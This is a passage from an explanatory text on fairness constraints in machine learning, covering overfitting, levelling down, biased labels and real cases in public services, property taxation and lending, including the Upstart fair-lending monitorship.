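A fairness constraint limits unfairness on the training records. A simple model usually behaves similarly on new records, but a large neural network can fit the training records perfectly and then make many mistakes on new ones. If a network classifies every training record correctly, its true positive rate is 100% in every group, so a penalty for violating equal opportunity is zero. On new records, the rates might be 85% in one group and 65% in another.

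*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) studied MinDiff, a penalty for equal opportunity in Google's TensorFlow software. MinDiff improved fairness in smaller networks but was likely to be ineffective in networks large enough to fit all the training data. Once such a network had fitted every label, there was no gap left on the training data for the penalty to reduce, which the paper calls an "illusion of fairness". At a given level of fairness, a smaller network could make fewer errors than a larger one, although the larger one was more accurate without the penalty.

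A demographic parity penalty still affects training when the network fits the training labels perfectly, because selection rates still differ between groups whose base rates differ. But the network may remove this gap by changing its output for particular training records, which would do little to reduce the gap among new people.

Cherepanova and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, found that fairness constraints could increase unfairness on test data. A constraint that did work for one attribute could reduce fairness for another. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, a penalty that made the network's performance more equal between the sexes made it less equal between age groups. They suggest that a large network's decision boundary is so flexible that changing it to suit one attribute can easily distort it for another.

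As a remedy, Cherepanova and colleagues tried applying the penalty to separate records that the network had not already memorised, but fairness still failed to carry over to the test set. The network could overfit the new records too, and the penalties approximated the fairness measures poorly, as Zafar's covariance also does.

Other remedies make it harder for the network to overfit. The MinDiff study combined the penalty with limits on weight size, early stopping, and "flooding", which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level. All three keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so errors remain for the penalty to act on. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adjusting only the final layer for fairness, so far fewer weights can overfit.

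Sulaiman (2026), in *From Data to Fair Decisions*, argues that adjusting only the final layer may not be enough, because it can't recover details that distinguish qualified from unqualified members of a group if earlier layers have discarded them. Sulaiman's method inserts a small trainable layer before the final one and keeps the rest of the network fixed. With any remedy, a low penalty during training is not evidence of fair decisions, so the gap has to be measured on people whose data wasn't used in training.

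### Who bears the cost

An average loss of accuracy doesn't show which people received worse decisions. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of loan applicants, and half of each group would repay. For group A, the best classifier approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters. The bank has less informative records for group B, so the best classifier for that group approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters.

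The most accurate way to satisfy equalised odds exactly is to make group A's decisions as poor as group B's. The bank can do this by replacing a quarter of group A's decisions with coin tosses. The true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, and the false positive rate becomes 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. Accuracy in group A falls from 90% to 80%, and nobody in group B is better off. If the two groups' rates may differ by up to 5 points, the bank needs coin tosses for only an eighth of group A's decisions, and the group's accuracy is 85%.

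Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They use the term both for lowering the better-off group to the level of the worse-off one and for making every group worse off, as some of the image classifiers in Zietlow's experiments did. They attribute the problem to criteria that measure only how performance is distributed between groups. Such a criterion gives zero unfairness whether both groups have a true positive rate of 80% or both have 90%. They argue that this conflicts with the field's aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged people.

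One could defend levelling down by arguing that equality has value even when nobody gains directly, for example if unequal error rates mark one group as inferior. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't rule out such a defence, but they find that researchers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to support one. They propose judging a system by the harms people suffer and the opportunities they gain, instead of treating a smaller gap as the goal in itself.

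The bank would therefore report each group's rates before and after the intervention, as well as the gap between the groups. It could then look for ways to help group B directly. Better records might raise accuracy for group B to 90% and satisfy equalised odds without harming group A. Without better records, a lower threshold for group B could raise its true positive rate to 90%, which would achieve equal opportunity. But more people who can't repay would get loans, which may harm them as well as the bank. Zafar's rule against withdrawing positive decisions from the favoured group is another safeguard.

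### What Adult and COMPAS can show

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls Adult, COMPAS and German Credit the field's de facto benchmark, despite their known problems. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists dozens of papers that use Adult. Using the same few datasets makes results easier to compare, but researchers who keep designing methods for them may find solutions that suit few other datasets.

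If a method leaves a large selection gap on Adult, it doesn't always produce parity. Adult is much less informative about how much accuracy classifiers usually lose when they are made fairer. ACS Income, which Ding's team designed as a modern counterpart, poses what looks like the same task with very different figures. The constant predictor is 59% accurate instead of 75%, and the gap between men and women is about 9 points instead of 17. A method therefore has a smaller gap to close on ACS Income, and predicting the same outcome for everyone loses far more accuracy there.

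Both datasets record people's incomes, not decisions about them. Predicting that someone earns more than $50,000 doesn't benefit that person, and a wrong prediction harms no one. The experiments therefore can't show whether the people a fairer classifier selects would benefit, or what its mistakes would cost a lender or an employer.

COMPAS concerns a real decision, but Cruz and Hardt excluded it because of problems with how the data were collected. These include measurement bias and leakage, where the features contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the decision is made. Ordinary training is also only 12 percentage points more accurate on COMPAS than always predicting the same outcome, so a fairness method has little accuracy to lose. Cruz and Hardt also excluded German Credit, whose records date from 1973 to 1975 and contain coding errors that make it impossible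 to recover each person's sex. Islam's team used sex as the sensitive attribute for that dataset, so their results there may not measure fairness between men and women.

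## When the recorded labels are biased

Suppose an employer has records on two groups, A and B, of 100 applicants each. Both groups contain 50 qualified people, but the records wrongly list 10 of those in group B as unqualified. The recorded base rates are therefore 50% for group A and 40% for group B, although the true rate is 50% for both.

| Who is selected | Selected in A and B | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
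|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone recorded as qualified | 50 and 40 | 100% | 95% |
| Everyone truly qualified | 50 and 50 | 95% | 100% |
| Everyone recorded as qualified, plus 10 unqualified people in B | 50 and 50 | 95% | 90% |
| Everyone recorded as qualified, except 10 people in A | 40 and 40 | 95% | 90% |

Moving from the first rule to the second raises true accuracy by five points. An experimenter who scored the rules against the records would conclude that demographic parity lowers accuracy by five points, but that apparent loss is caused by errors in the records. The base-rate bound leads to the same mistake because it is calculated as if the recorded labels were correct.

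Parity doesn't guarantee this improvement. The last three rules all satisfy parity and are equally accurate on the recorded labels, but two of them are less accurate on the true labels than the rule that ignored fairness. Whether fair training finds the right one depends on how the recorded labels became biased.

### A model of biased records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint leads training on biased records to the best true classifier. Their classifier is group-aware. It selects the same share of each group and is wrong about a share e of people, with its mistakes spread evenly among those it selects and those it refuses. This makes the true base rates equal. The records for group A are accurate, but two things happen to group B:

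1. Some people go missing. Each qualified person stays in the data with probability β₊, and each unqualified person with probability β₋.
2. Each remaining qualified person gets the label "unqualified" with probability v.

These probabilities don't depend on a person's other features. Suppose each group has 100 people, the best classifier selects 50 of them, and e is 20%. In each group, 40 of the 50 people it selects are qualified, and 10 of the 50 it rejects are also qualified. The data includes everyone in group B, but labels 60% of its qualified people as unqualified.

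| Group B | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 people the best classifier selects | 16 | 34 |
| The 50 people it refuses | 4 | 46 |

Ordinary training would refuse everyone in group B, because most people in each row are labelled "unqualified". True accuracy in the group would fall from 80% to 50%. With milder mislabelling, such as v = 20%, the first row would have 32 people labelled "qualified" and 18 labelled "unqualified". Ordinary training would still select all 50, and true accuracy would stay at 80%.

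The equal opportunity constraint prevents the mistake. The best classifier selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A and 16 of the 20 people recorded as qualified in group B. Both rates are 80%, so it satisfies the constraint even on the biased records. A classifier that refuses everyone in group B must now refuse everyone in group A too. Measured on the records, the best classifier makes 58 errors, compared with 70 for refusing everyone and 130 for selecting everyone.

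### Why equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

The general proof has four steps:

1. Random removal and relabelling affect qualified people equally on both sides of the decision boundary. The best classifier's true positive rate in group B stays the same, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records.
2. Another classifier might refuse some people whom the best one selects and select some whom it refuses. Within a group, shrinking both deviations together can keep the true positive rate fixed while lowering the recorded error. The search can therefore ignore classifiers that deviate in both directions.
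3. Equal opportunity then requires the same deviation, of the same size, in both groups.
4. The recorded error changes linearly with the size of that deviation, so the minimum lies at one end of the range. Only three candidates remain: the best classifier, refusing everybody and selecting everybody.

With q for group B's share of the population, the best classifier has the fewest recorded errors when

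(1 − q)(1 − 2e) + q[(1 − e)(1 − 2v)β₊ − eβ₋] > 0

(1 − q)(1 − 2e) + q[(1 − e)β₋ − e(1 − 2v)β₊] > 0

The first condition rules out refusing everybody, and the second rules out selecting everybody. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.12 and 0.72. If group B is at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, as long as some qualified people in group B keep their correct label. This is because group A is large and its records are accurate, so distorting decisions there would add too many errors. The proof assumes unlimited data and a program that finds the true minimum.

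### The constraint has to match the bias

Equalised odds can't correct the mislabelling in this example. Measured against the recorded labels, the best classifier has a false positive rate of 20% in group A (10 of 50) and 42.5% in group B (34 of 80), so the constraint excludes it. Equalised odds does work, under suitable conditions, when people are missing from the data but the labels are right.

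Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Suppose half of each group is qualified and a perfect classifier exists, but half of group B's qualified people are missing from the data. The perfect classifier selects half of group A but only a third of those remaining in group B, so it violates parity. Relabelling people doesn't remove them from the data, so in the example of 60% mislabelling, the best classifier still selects half of each group and satisfies parity. Blum and Stangl, by contrast, thought that parity had similar limitations under mislabelling.

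Sharma and Deshpande (2024) later derived conditions for demographic parity in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* When mislabelling is the only bias, these conditions are identical to the two for equal opportunity. The paper's formula treats the mix of features in each group as unchanged, so it doesn't overturn the counterexample in which people are missing from the data.

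Equal opportunity also fails if the errors are not random. Suppose all 10 mislabelled people in the opening example live in one district. A classifier that refuses them fits the records perfectly and has a recorded true positive rate of 100% in both groups. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity.

Another remedy is to give more weight to people recorded as qualified in group B until their weighted share matches group A's. In the example with 60% mislabelling, the 20 people recorded as qualified each count four times. The first row of the table becomes 64 against 34 and the second 16 against 46, so ordinary training finds the best classifier. Reweighting can correct either kind of bias alone but may fail when they occur together. Suppose group B has 6 qualified and 18 unqualified people. Half of the qualified people are mislabelled, and two thirds of the unqualified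 people are missing from the data. Then 3 of the 12 remaining people are recorded as qualified, which is the original 25%, so there appears to be nothing to correct. But the labels of the 6 people who are really qualified are split evenly, so selecting them does not improve accuracy on the recorded labels.

### Extensions and limits

Sharma and Deshpande found a simpler way to see why the constraint works. If a person in group B is qualified with true probability p, the biased records give the probability

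(1 − v)p / [(1 − c)p + c], where c = β₋/β₊

In the example with 60% mislabelling, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.32 and 0.08. Both are below one half, but their order is unchanged, so any threshold between them selects the right people. Equal opportunity requires lowering group B's threshold into that range.

They used this approach to prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let the chance of error vary between people, up to a maximum of e, as long as the base rates remain equal. For arbitrary data, they considered a classifier that may decline to decide doubtful cases. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, a classifier trained under the constraint makes the same decision in every one of those cases.

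The paper's result for restricted models, such as linear ones, is weaker. It requires that the best classifier stay the best when the probabilities change by a small amount ε, and that qualified and unqualified people remain in the data at nearly equal rates, β₊ and β₋. With the paper's illustrative ε of 0.05, β₊ must be within 5% of β₋.

Sharma and Deshpande also concluded that the constraint eventually stops working under repeated rounds of bias. Suppose group B is a quarter of the population, e is 20%, and each round removes a fifth of the group's unqualified people. Their formula allows at most six rounds. But seven such rounds have the same effect as one round that keeps 21% of these people, which comfortably meets the single-round conditions, so the bound can't be right in general. Repeated removal still leaves fewer records to learn from, which matters in practice because the theorems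 assume unlimited data.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

Real records rarely come with a set of correct labels, so some researchers treat an existing dataset as correct and deliberately corrupt the training labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, did this with COMPAS and also simulated data from scratch. They trained classifiers on the corrupted labels, scored each one on both the corrupted and uncorrupted labels, and averaged the results over ten runs. They tested two methods for achieving demographic parity. One was Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, which weights records so that group and label become unrelated. The other was a penalty on the squared gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities, applied either to the training records or to separate unlabeled records.

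The fairer classifiers sometimes had a lower F1 score on the corrupted labels, which is the usual trade-off. But they scored higher than ordinarily trained classifiers on the original labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers corrupted more labels. This held when the true base rates were equal, which the researchers ensured in COMPAS by resampling the test data. When they kept the real difference in base rates, training for fairness lowered the F1 score on the original labels at low levels of label bias and raised it only once the bias was large enough.

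Equal base rates allow parity and accuracy to improve together, so the experiment is partly circular. Wick and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that a random classifier also satisfies parity, so parity did not guarantee an improvement in accuracy.

The second experiment in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) kept label bias at 20% and made positive cases from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data. Reweighing and the penalty on the training records both overcorrected and began to favour the protected group, as expected when parity is measured on a distorted sample. The penalty on unlabelled records kept selection rates almost equal throughout, because those records were representative of the population. One NeurIPS reviewer called the assumption of fair unlabelled data a critical limitation and questioned how such data could be collected.

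Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, applied Blum and Stangl's model to the training portions of Adult, Bank, COMPAS, German Credit and a synthetic dataset. They tried every combination of ten values for β₊ and ten for β₋, from 0.1 to 1, and separately ten mislabelling rates from 0 to 90%. They trained each classifier five times in each of these 110 settings and left the test data unchanged. Their main fairness measure was the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

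Many fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and often ended up worse on both measures than plain logistic regression trained on the uncorrupted data. The prejudice remover was so unstable that some of its results fell outside the plots. The simpler version of Agarwal's method, which picks a single classifier from a grid, was also very unstable. Agarwal's randomised classifier changed little, as did reweighing and its adaptive version. Plain logistic regression trained on the biased data was also reasonably stable, and was often fairer than many of the methods designed for fairness.

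Stability means only that a method's results change little, so a stable method can still be consistently inaccurate. The researchers also proved a bound on the loss of the reweighing classifier, but it is too loose to be reassuring. Even with unlimited data and equal numbers in every combination of group and label, the bound is 16 times the lowest possible loss. If the best classifier were wrong 10% of the time, the bound on the error rate would be 160%.

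### When the features are worse for one group

Labels can be accurate while the features are less informative about one group. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with exam scores. In the privileged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. Within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified people follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and half the group is qualified.

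The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other group. The first rejects 2.3% of qualified people and the second rejects 6.7%, which violates equal opportunity. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 makes these rates equal but raises that group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%, because more unqualified people pass.

In "ideal" data, unqualified people in the second group would also score 0 on average. The cut-off of 2 would then be the most accurate, with an error rate of 2.3%, and would also satisfy equal opportunity. Using an approximation to the error rate, Dutta and colleagues proved that such data always exist in their setting. They concluded that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal data instead of biased data.

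That conclusion doesn't follow for someone who has to make decisions now. The labels in this example are correct, so an employer who lowers the cut-off will hire more unqualified people. Under the theorem, ideal data exist whatever caused the difference between the groups, and Dutta and colleagues note that many different ideal datasets may fit. The existence of one therefore isn't evidence that the group's scores are unfairly distorted.

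Their other proposal, collecting more information, lowers the real error rate. An extra feature helps exactly when it adds information about the outcome that the existing features don't provide. Suppose the employer gives the second group another test, with independent scores that average 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified people. The group's lowest possible error rate then falls from 6.7% to 5.7%.

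### Tests with less biased labels

A few datasets contain both a biased label and a better one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used records of 856 school students that included people's guesses of how each student would do and the students' actual results. The researchers trained classifiers on the guesses, then scored the classifiers against both labels, averaging over five splits of the data. The sensitive attributes were sex and parents' education.

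Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer who had only the biased labels would have chosen badly. This is better evidence than an experiment with invented errors, because real people made these mistakes. But it comes from one small dataset, and the actual results may also reflect unequal treatment at school.

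*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fairness constraint with an explicit assumption about how the labels became biased. The classifier predicts the true label, a small program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares that with the actual record. If the classifier gives an applicant from a poor neighbourhood an 80% chance of being able to repay, and loan officers wrongly refuse 21% of such applicants who could repay, the predicted chance of a recorded approval is 0.8 × 0.79, or 63%. After training, the developer removes the conversion and uses the 80% prediction directly.

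On the same student data, this method had a higher F1 score than the alternatives when scored against the actual results. The alternatives wrongly looked better when scored against the guesses.

Fairness penalties do not always help when labels are biased. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested methods for models that mark which part of a picture an object covers. The models were trained on outlines drawn too small. On a set of celebrity photographs, a fairness penalty gave little or no improvement, and only one of the tested methods consistently reduced the true gap in performance.

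### What the records can't reveal

The main objection to all these corrections is that it's usually impossible to tell from the records alone whether the labels are biased. In the opening example, the records show 50 qualified people in group A and 40 in group B. They would look the same if group B really had only 40. In that case, the rule that follows the records would be 100% accurate, and parity would lower true accuracy to 95% at best. The same constraint can therefore raise true accuracy by five points or lower it by five, depending on whether the labels are biased. Wick's experiment on COMPAS with unequal base rates showed the same kind of harm.

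Adriaensen and colleagues point out that if a program tries to learn the mislabelling rates together with the classifier, several different answers fit the records equally well, and some of them are biased. More computation therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) builds on Wick's work by generating fair labels from a causal model. This doesn't solve the problem either, because accuracy on simulated labels shows how a classifier would perform if the causal model were right, but not whether the model is right.

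Evidence from outside the records can help. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by citing offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. A developer can also limit the damage without knowing how biased the labels are. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses the gap in a model's output when the same application appears to come from a man instead of a woman. In its formula, label bias adds to this gap the product of two numbers: how much more the labels favour men, and how much more strongly the male version's features point to a man. If these are 0.2 and 0.3, label bias adds 0.06. Using features that reveal less about sex shrinks the second number, but it doesn't remove any gap the model would have even if trained on perfectly fair labels.

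The most direct response is to check some of the labels. Adriaensen and colleagues estimate mislabelling rates from a small subset of cases that have both the biased label and a better one. Suppose a large employer has records with the same proportions as the opening example, where one in six people recorded as unqualified in group B is really qualified. If the employer re-examined a random 300 of them, it would expect to find about 50 mistakes. It would then estimate the group's true base rate at about 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, assuming that the people recorded as qualified really are. The employer would need to check that assumption too, and take a similar sample from group A.

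Checked labels also give a fairer test of the finished classifier. In the image study, comparing a model's outlines with clean ones showed the presence and direction of the bias much more clearly than comparing them with the faulty ones, even at the most extreme level of bias. A model trained on outlines that are too small also draws small outlines, so its outlines match the faulty labels.

An audit of the labels works only if the reviewers' labels are more accurate than the original ones. Reviewers who share the original assessors' prejudices will confirm their mistakes. For some decisions, no reviewer can determine the correct label. For example, a bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

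## Evidence from lending, taxation and public services

Public agencies and lenders that try to make real decisions fairer rarely add a fairness penalty to training. A research team working with US and Salvadoran agencies set a separate threshold for each group. Amsterdam reweighted its training records, and the monitor of an online lender searched many models for a less discriminatory one. Researchers comparing credit-scoring methods tested a penalty, but on past loan records instead of live decisions.

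### Choosing who gets help

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that could each take only a limited number of cases. Three came from the team's own projects with government agencies. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where donors pay for classroom supplies.

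| Programme | Outcome to predict | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for students in San Salvador | Not returning to school the next year | 10,000 | Over-age for their grade, or not |
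| Help with classroom funding requests | Request not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | School poverty |

The fairness criterion was equal opportunity. For example, among people who would later be jailed, the same share of each group should get a place. The team measured accuracy by *precision*, the share of places that went to cases where the predicted outcome occurred. They trained ordinary models, then chose a threshold for each group using one period's records and tested the thresholds on the next period's.

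Before this adjustment, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The thresholds removed much of the disparity in all four programmes, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in each. That is fewer than five of the 500 places in Kansas, but it could be almost 100 of the 10,000 in El Salvador.

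### Why a short list can make fairness cheap

Suppose a programme has 500 places, and groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who need one. An ordinary model gives 300 places to group A and 200 to group B, and 60% of the people it picks in each group need a place. It therefore reaches 180 people in need in group A and 120 in group B, for true positive rates of 18% and 12%. Group A's rate is 50% higher, but the difference is only 60 people.

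To close the gap, the programme moves places from the lowest-scoring people on group A's list to the next people in line in group B. Suppose 50% of the people it drops need help, compared with 45% of the people it adds. Moving about 63 places makes the two rates equal. The programme then drops about 32 people who need help and adds about 28, so precision falls from 60% to 59.4%.

The same step can lower precision more on a long list. With 3,000 places, the model might reach 80% of those in need in group A and 60% in group B. To close that gap, it has to move 800 places from group A to group B. Because the cutoff is so far down the ranking, perhaps only 15% of the people it drops from group A and 10% of those it adds from group B need help. The model therefore loses 40 correct choices, or 1.3 points of precision.

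Rodolfa and colleagues offered this as one hypothesis, and another was that their models predicted about equally well for each group. Their data don't confirm the first, because precision was almost identical with and without the adjustment for every number of places they tried in the Kansas programme. Even the longest list may have been too short for the effect to appear, or the second explanation may matter more.

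Fair training can also fail when the model is used to pick a short list. The team tried Zafar's constraint on false negative rates in Kansas and then selected the 500 people with the highest scores. This list was no fairer than the top 500 from an unconstrained model. The constraint applies at the classifier's decision boundary, but the cutoff for the top 500 falls elsewhere in the ranking.

One team chose all four cases, and the agencies in three of them had asked for help and cared about fairness. Another agency might have worse data on its smaller groups, and the team expects larger losses where the features predict much less well for one group. The comparisons also used historical records, so they don't show how staff would act on the adjusted lists. Precision also leaves out the people who lose a place. In the example, 63 people in group A lose theirs, and about half of them need it.

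### Better data for property taxes

US counties tax a home in proportion to its estimated value. The estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so the owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Economists call such a tax *regressive*. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. By one of their measures, 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

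They treated the sale price as the correct value and measured accuracy by the average percentage error. One of their three fairness measures, the *price-related differential*, divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. Professional guidelines treat anything above 1.03 as regressive. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05. The ratio of the totals is 0.96, so the differential is 1.05 divided by 0.96, or about 1.09. The average error is 15%.

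Lack of information produces this pattern. An assessor who knows only a home's size and age can't tell a run-down house from a renovated one, so both get estimates near the average. Better data lets the assessor value the two houses differently. If the county in the example revised its estimates to $105,000 and $390,000, the average error would fall to 3.75% and the differential to 1.02.

Smith and colleagues tested this without any fairness penalty, constraint or group threshold. In one experiment, they trained a simple model for each county on three characteristics of each property, and another on all the characteristics available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly between the two models in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In another experiment, they added census data on neighbourhoods, such as income and education but not race, to the counties' existing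 assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine, one improved and the other worsened.

The census data clearly changed both accuracy and fairness in 15% of counties, and nearly all of those counties improved on both. But accuracy can also improve while fairness worsens. In Cook County, Illinois, the owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their assessments four times as often as the owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal against an excessive assessment makes the estimates more accurate, but when most successful appeals come from owners of expensive homes, the tax becomes more regressive.

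The paper describes trade-offs as "domain dependent" because, under the definition of fairness used here, a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. Similarly, a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, but it violates demographic parity when base rates differ. The paper's result concerns improving the information behind a decision. It doesn't show how much accuracy a county that already uses its data well would lose by reducing regressivity further, and according to the paper, the finding may not extend to such counties. There may be few of them so far, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models of this kind.

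### What fairness costs a lender

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) measured the cost of fairness in profit instead of accuracy. They used seven sets of loan records, each covering between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants, with recorded repayment as the label. The sensitive attribute was whether an applicant was under 25. They compared eight fairness methods with ordinary models and estimated the profit per euro lent, assuming that a repaid loan earns about 27 cents per euro and that losses on defaults vary.

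The table gives the average changes. The error-rate gap combines the differences in true and false positive rates, and a minus sign in the last two columns means the gap grew.

| Method | Stage | Change in profit | Reduction in selection gap | Reduction in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Before training | −23% | 66% | 61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Before training | −11% | 5% | 5% |
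| Prejudice remover | During training | −4% | 12% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | During training | −14% | 9% | 3% |
| Meta fair algorithm | During training | −7% | −7% | −21% |
| Reject option | After training | −31% | 75% | 75% |
| Hardt's equalised odds method | After training | −60% | 26% | −11% |
| Separate calibration by group | After training | −27% | −85% | −108% |

In the average results reported by Kozodoi and colleagues, Kamishima's prejudice remover gave up 0.37% of profit for each 1% it took off the selection gap, compared with 0.35% for reweighing and 0.41% for the reject option, which reverses doubtful decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. These similar figures don't really support the researchers' conclusion that the best methods applied during training, such as the prejudice remover, balance profit and fairness best. The three methods seem to differ more in how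 far they narrowed the gap. The researchers had tuned the prejudice remover's penalty weight for profit, which would explain why it narrowed the gap so little.

Hardt's method performed very badly and even widened the gap it was meant to close. A result this poor is more likely due to the implementation than to group thresholds in general. Cruz and Hardt found that thresholds did at least as well as every alternative they tested.

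The authors also drew a frontier for each dataset. Lowering the error-rate gap to below 0.2 reduced profit by 4.9% on average, and eliminating it reduced profit by more than 35%. They describe a gap below 0.2 as a reasonable level of fairness at a low cost. But 0.2 is a wide gap. The COMPAS scores in Broward County, a standard example of unfairness, have a gap of 0.21 by the same formula.

The formula adds the difference in false positive rates to the difference in true positive rates before taking the absolute value, so a gap of +10 points in one can cancel a gap of −10 points in the other. A score of zero therefore doesn't guarantee equalised odds. The profit measure deducts 27 cents for every euro the lender refuses to somebody who would have repaid, on top of the interest the lender never earns, so the percentages don't match what a bank would see in its accounts.

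### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart, a US lending platform, approves and prices personal loans with a machine learning model that considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center warned that this could disadvantage communities of color. The three appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm's findings are unusually detailed for a review of a commercial lender, although it withheld many figures as confidential.

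The monitor divided the approval rate of Black applicants by that of white applicants. The 80% rule uses the same ratio, but the monitor applied a stricter cut-off of 90%, and the ratio fell below it. Under the traditional test for disparate impact, a lender cannot rely on the defence of business necessity if a less discriminatory alternative would serve its needs as well.

The monitor's team trained many versions of the model with different settings and input variables, and kept those that narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy. The team considered fairness when choosing among the trained models and did not add a fairness penalty to the loss function. None of the models used race as an input. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two candidate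 models.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure confidential) | At least 90% |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Investors' annual return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative would have raised its income. The expected losses fell on the banks and investors that supply the money, and Upstart could lose their business if its loans did worse than promised.

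To calculate the profit figures, the monitor had to treat the existing model's predictions as correct, so any model that disagreed with them looked worse. But in a test on past borrowers, all three models predicted too many defaults. Nobody knows how the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid, so the calculation also leaves out income from good customers whom only the alternative model would accept. Every study that relies on lenders' records has a similar gap.

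The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The two then disagreed about the general rule for accepting an alternative model. The monitor proposed accepting one if its average error fell within one standard error of the existing model's average, which was about 10 points. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same test sets.

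The two rules can disagree. Suppose the existing model's errors on five test sets are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and the alternative's error is 3 points higher on each. The standard error of the existing model's average is 3.5, so the alternative passes the monitor's test, but Upstart's comparison shows that it was worse every time. Upstart's method is better at detecting a real difference in accuracy, because the difficulty of each test set affects both models and cancels out.

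The monitor answered that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Upstart deploys models knowing that their performance will vary by several points, so it already accepts such variation. That is a reasonable argument about business needs, but a standard error is an odd way to set the limit. It shrinks with more testing, so a lender could rule out nearly every alternative by testing more. With 15 test sets instead of five, the monitor calculated a limit closer to 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met.

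The monitor also trained two models on older loans and compared them on loans from early 2019. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. However, the monitor had used data from after 2018 to decide which variables the fairer model should leave out, so the result is not good evidence that small differences shrink once a model is in use.

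The parties never agreed on this recommendation, but Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart adopted nearly all the others. It warns that lenders may rarely adopt a fairer model if it has to match the old model's measured accuracy exactly, because the old model was built to do well on that measure. In the monitor's experience, some loss of measured accuracy is common.

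Upstart said the monitor's rule would reduce its accuracy too much and proposed its own method, based on adversarial training. In a joint statement on its website, Upstart claimed that the method could substantially reduce the gap in approvals. The monitor did not check this claim, though doing so would have provided a rare field test of fair training.

### US credit law since 2025

The dispute was based on the assumption that lenders can be liable for disparate impact, a view federal regulators have since rejected for credit. In April 2025, an executive order required agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published the resulting lending rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, on April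 22, 2026, effective July 21.

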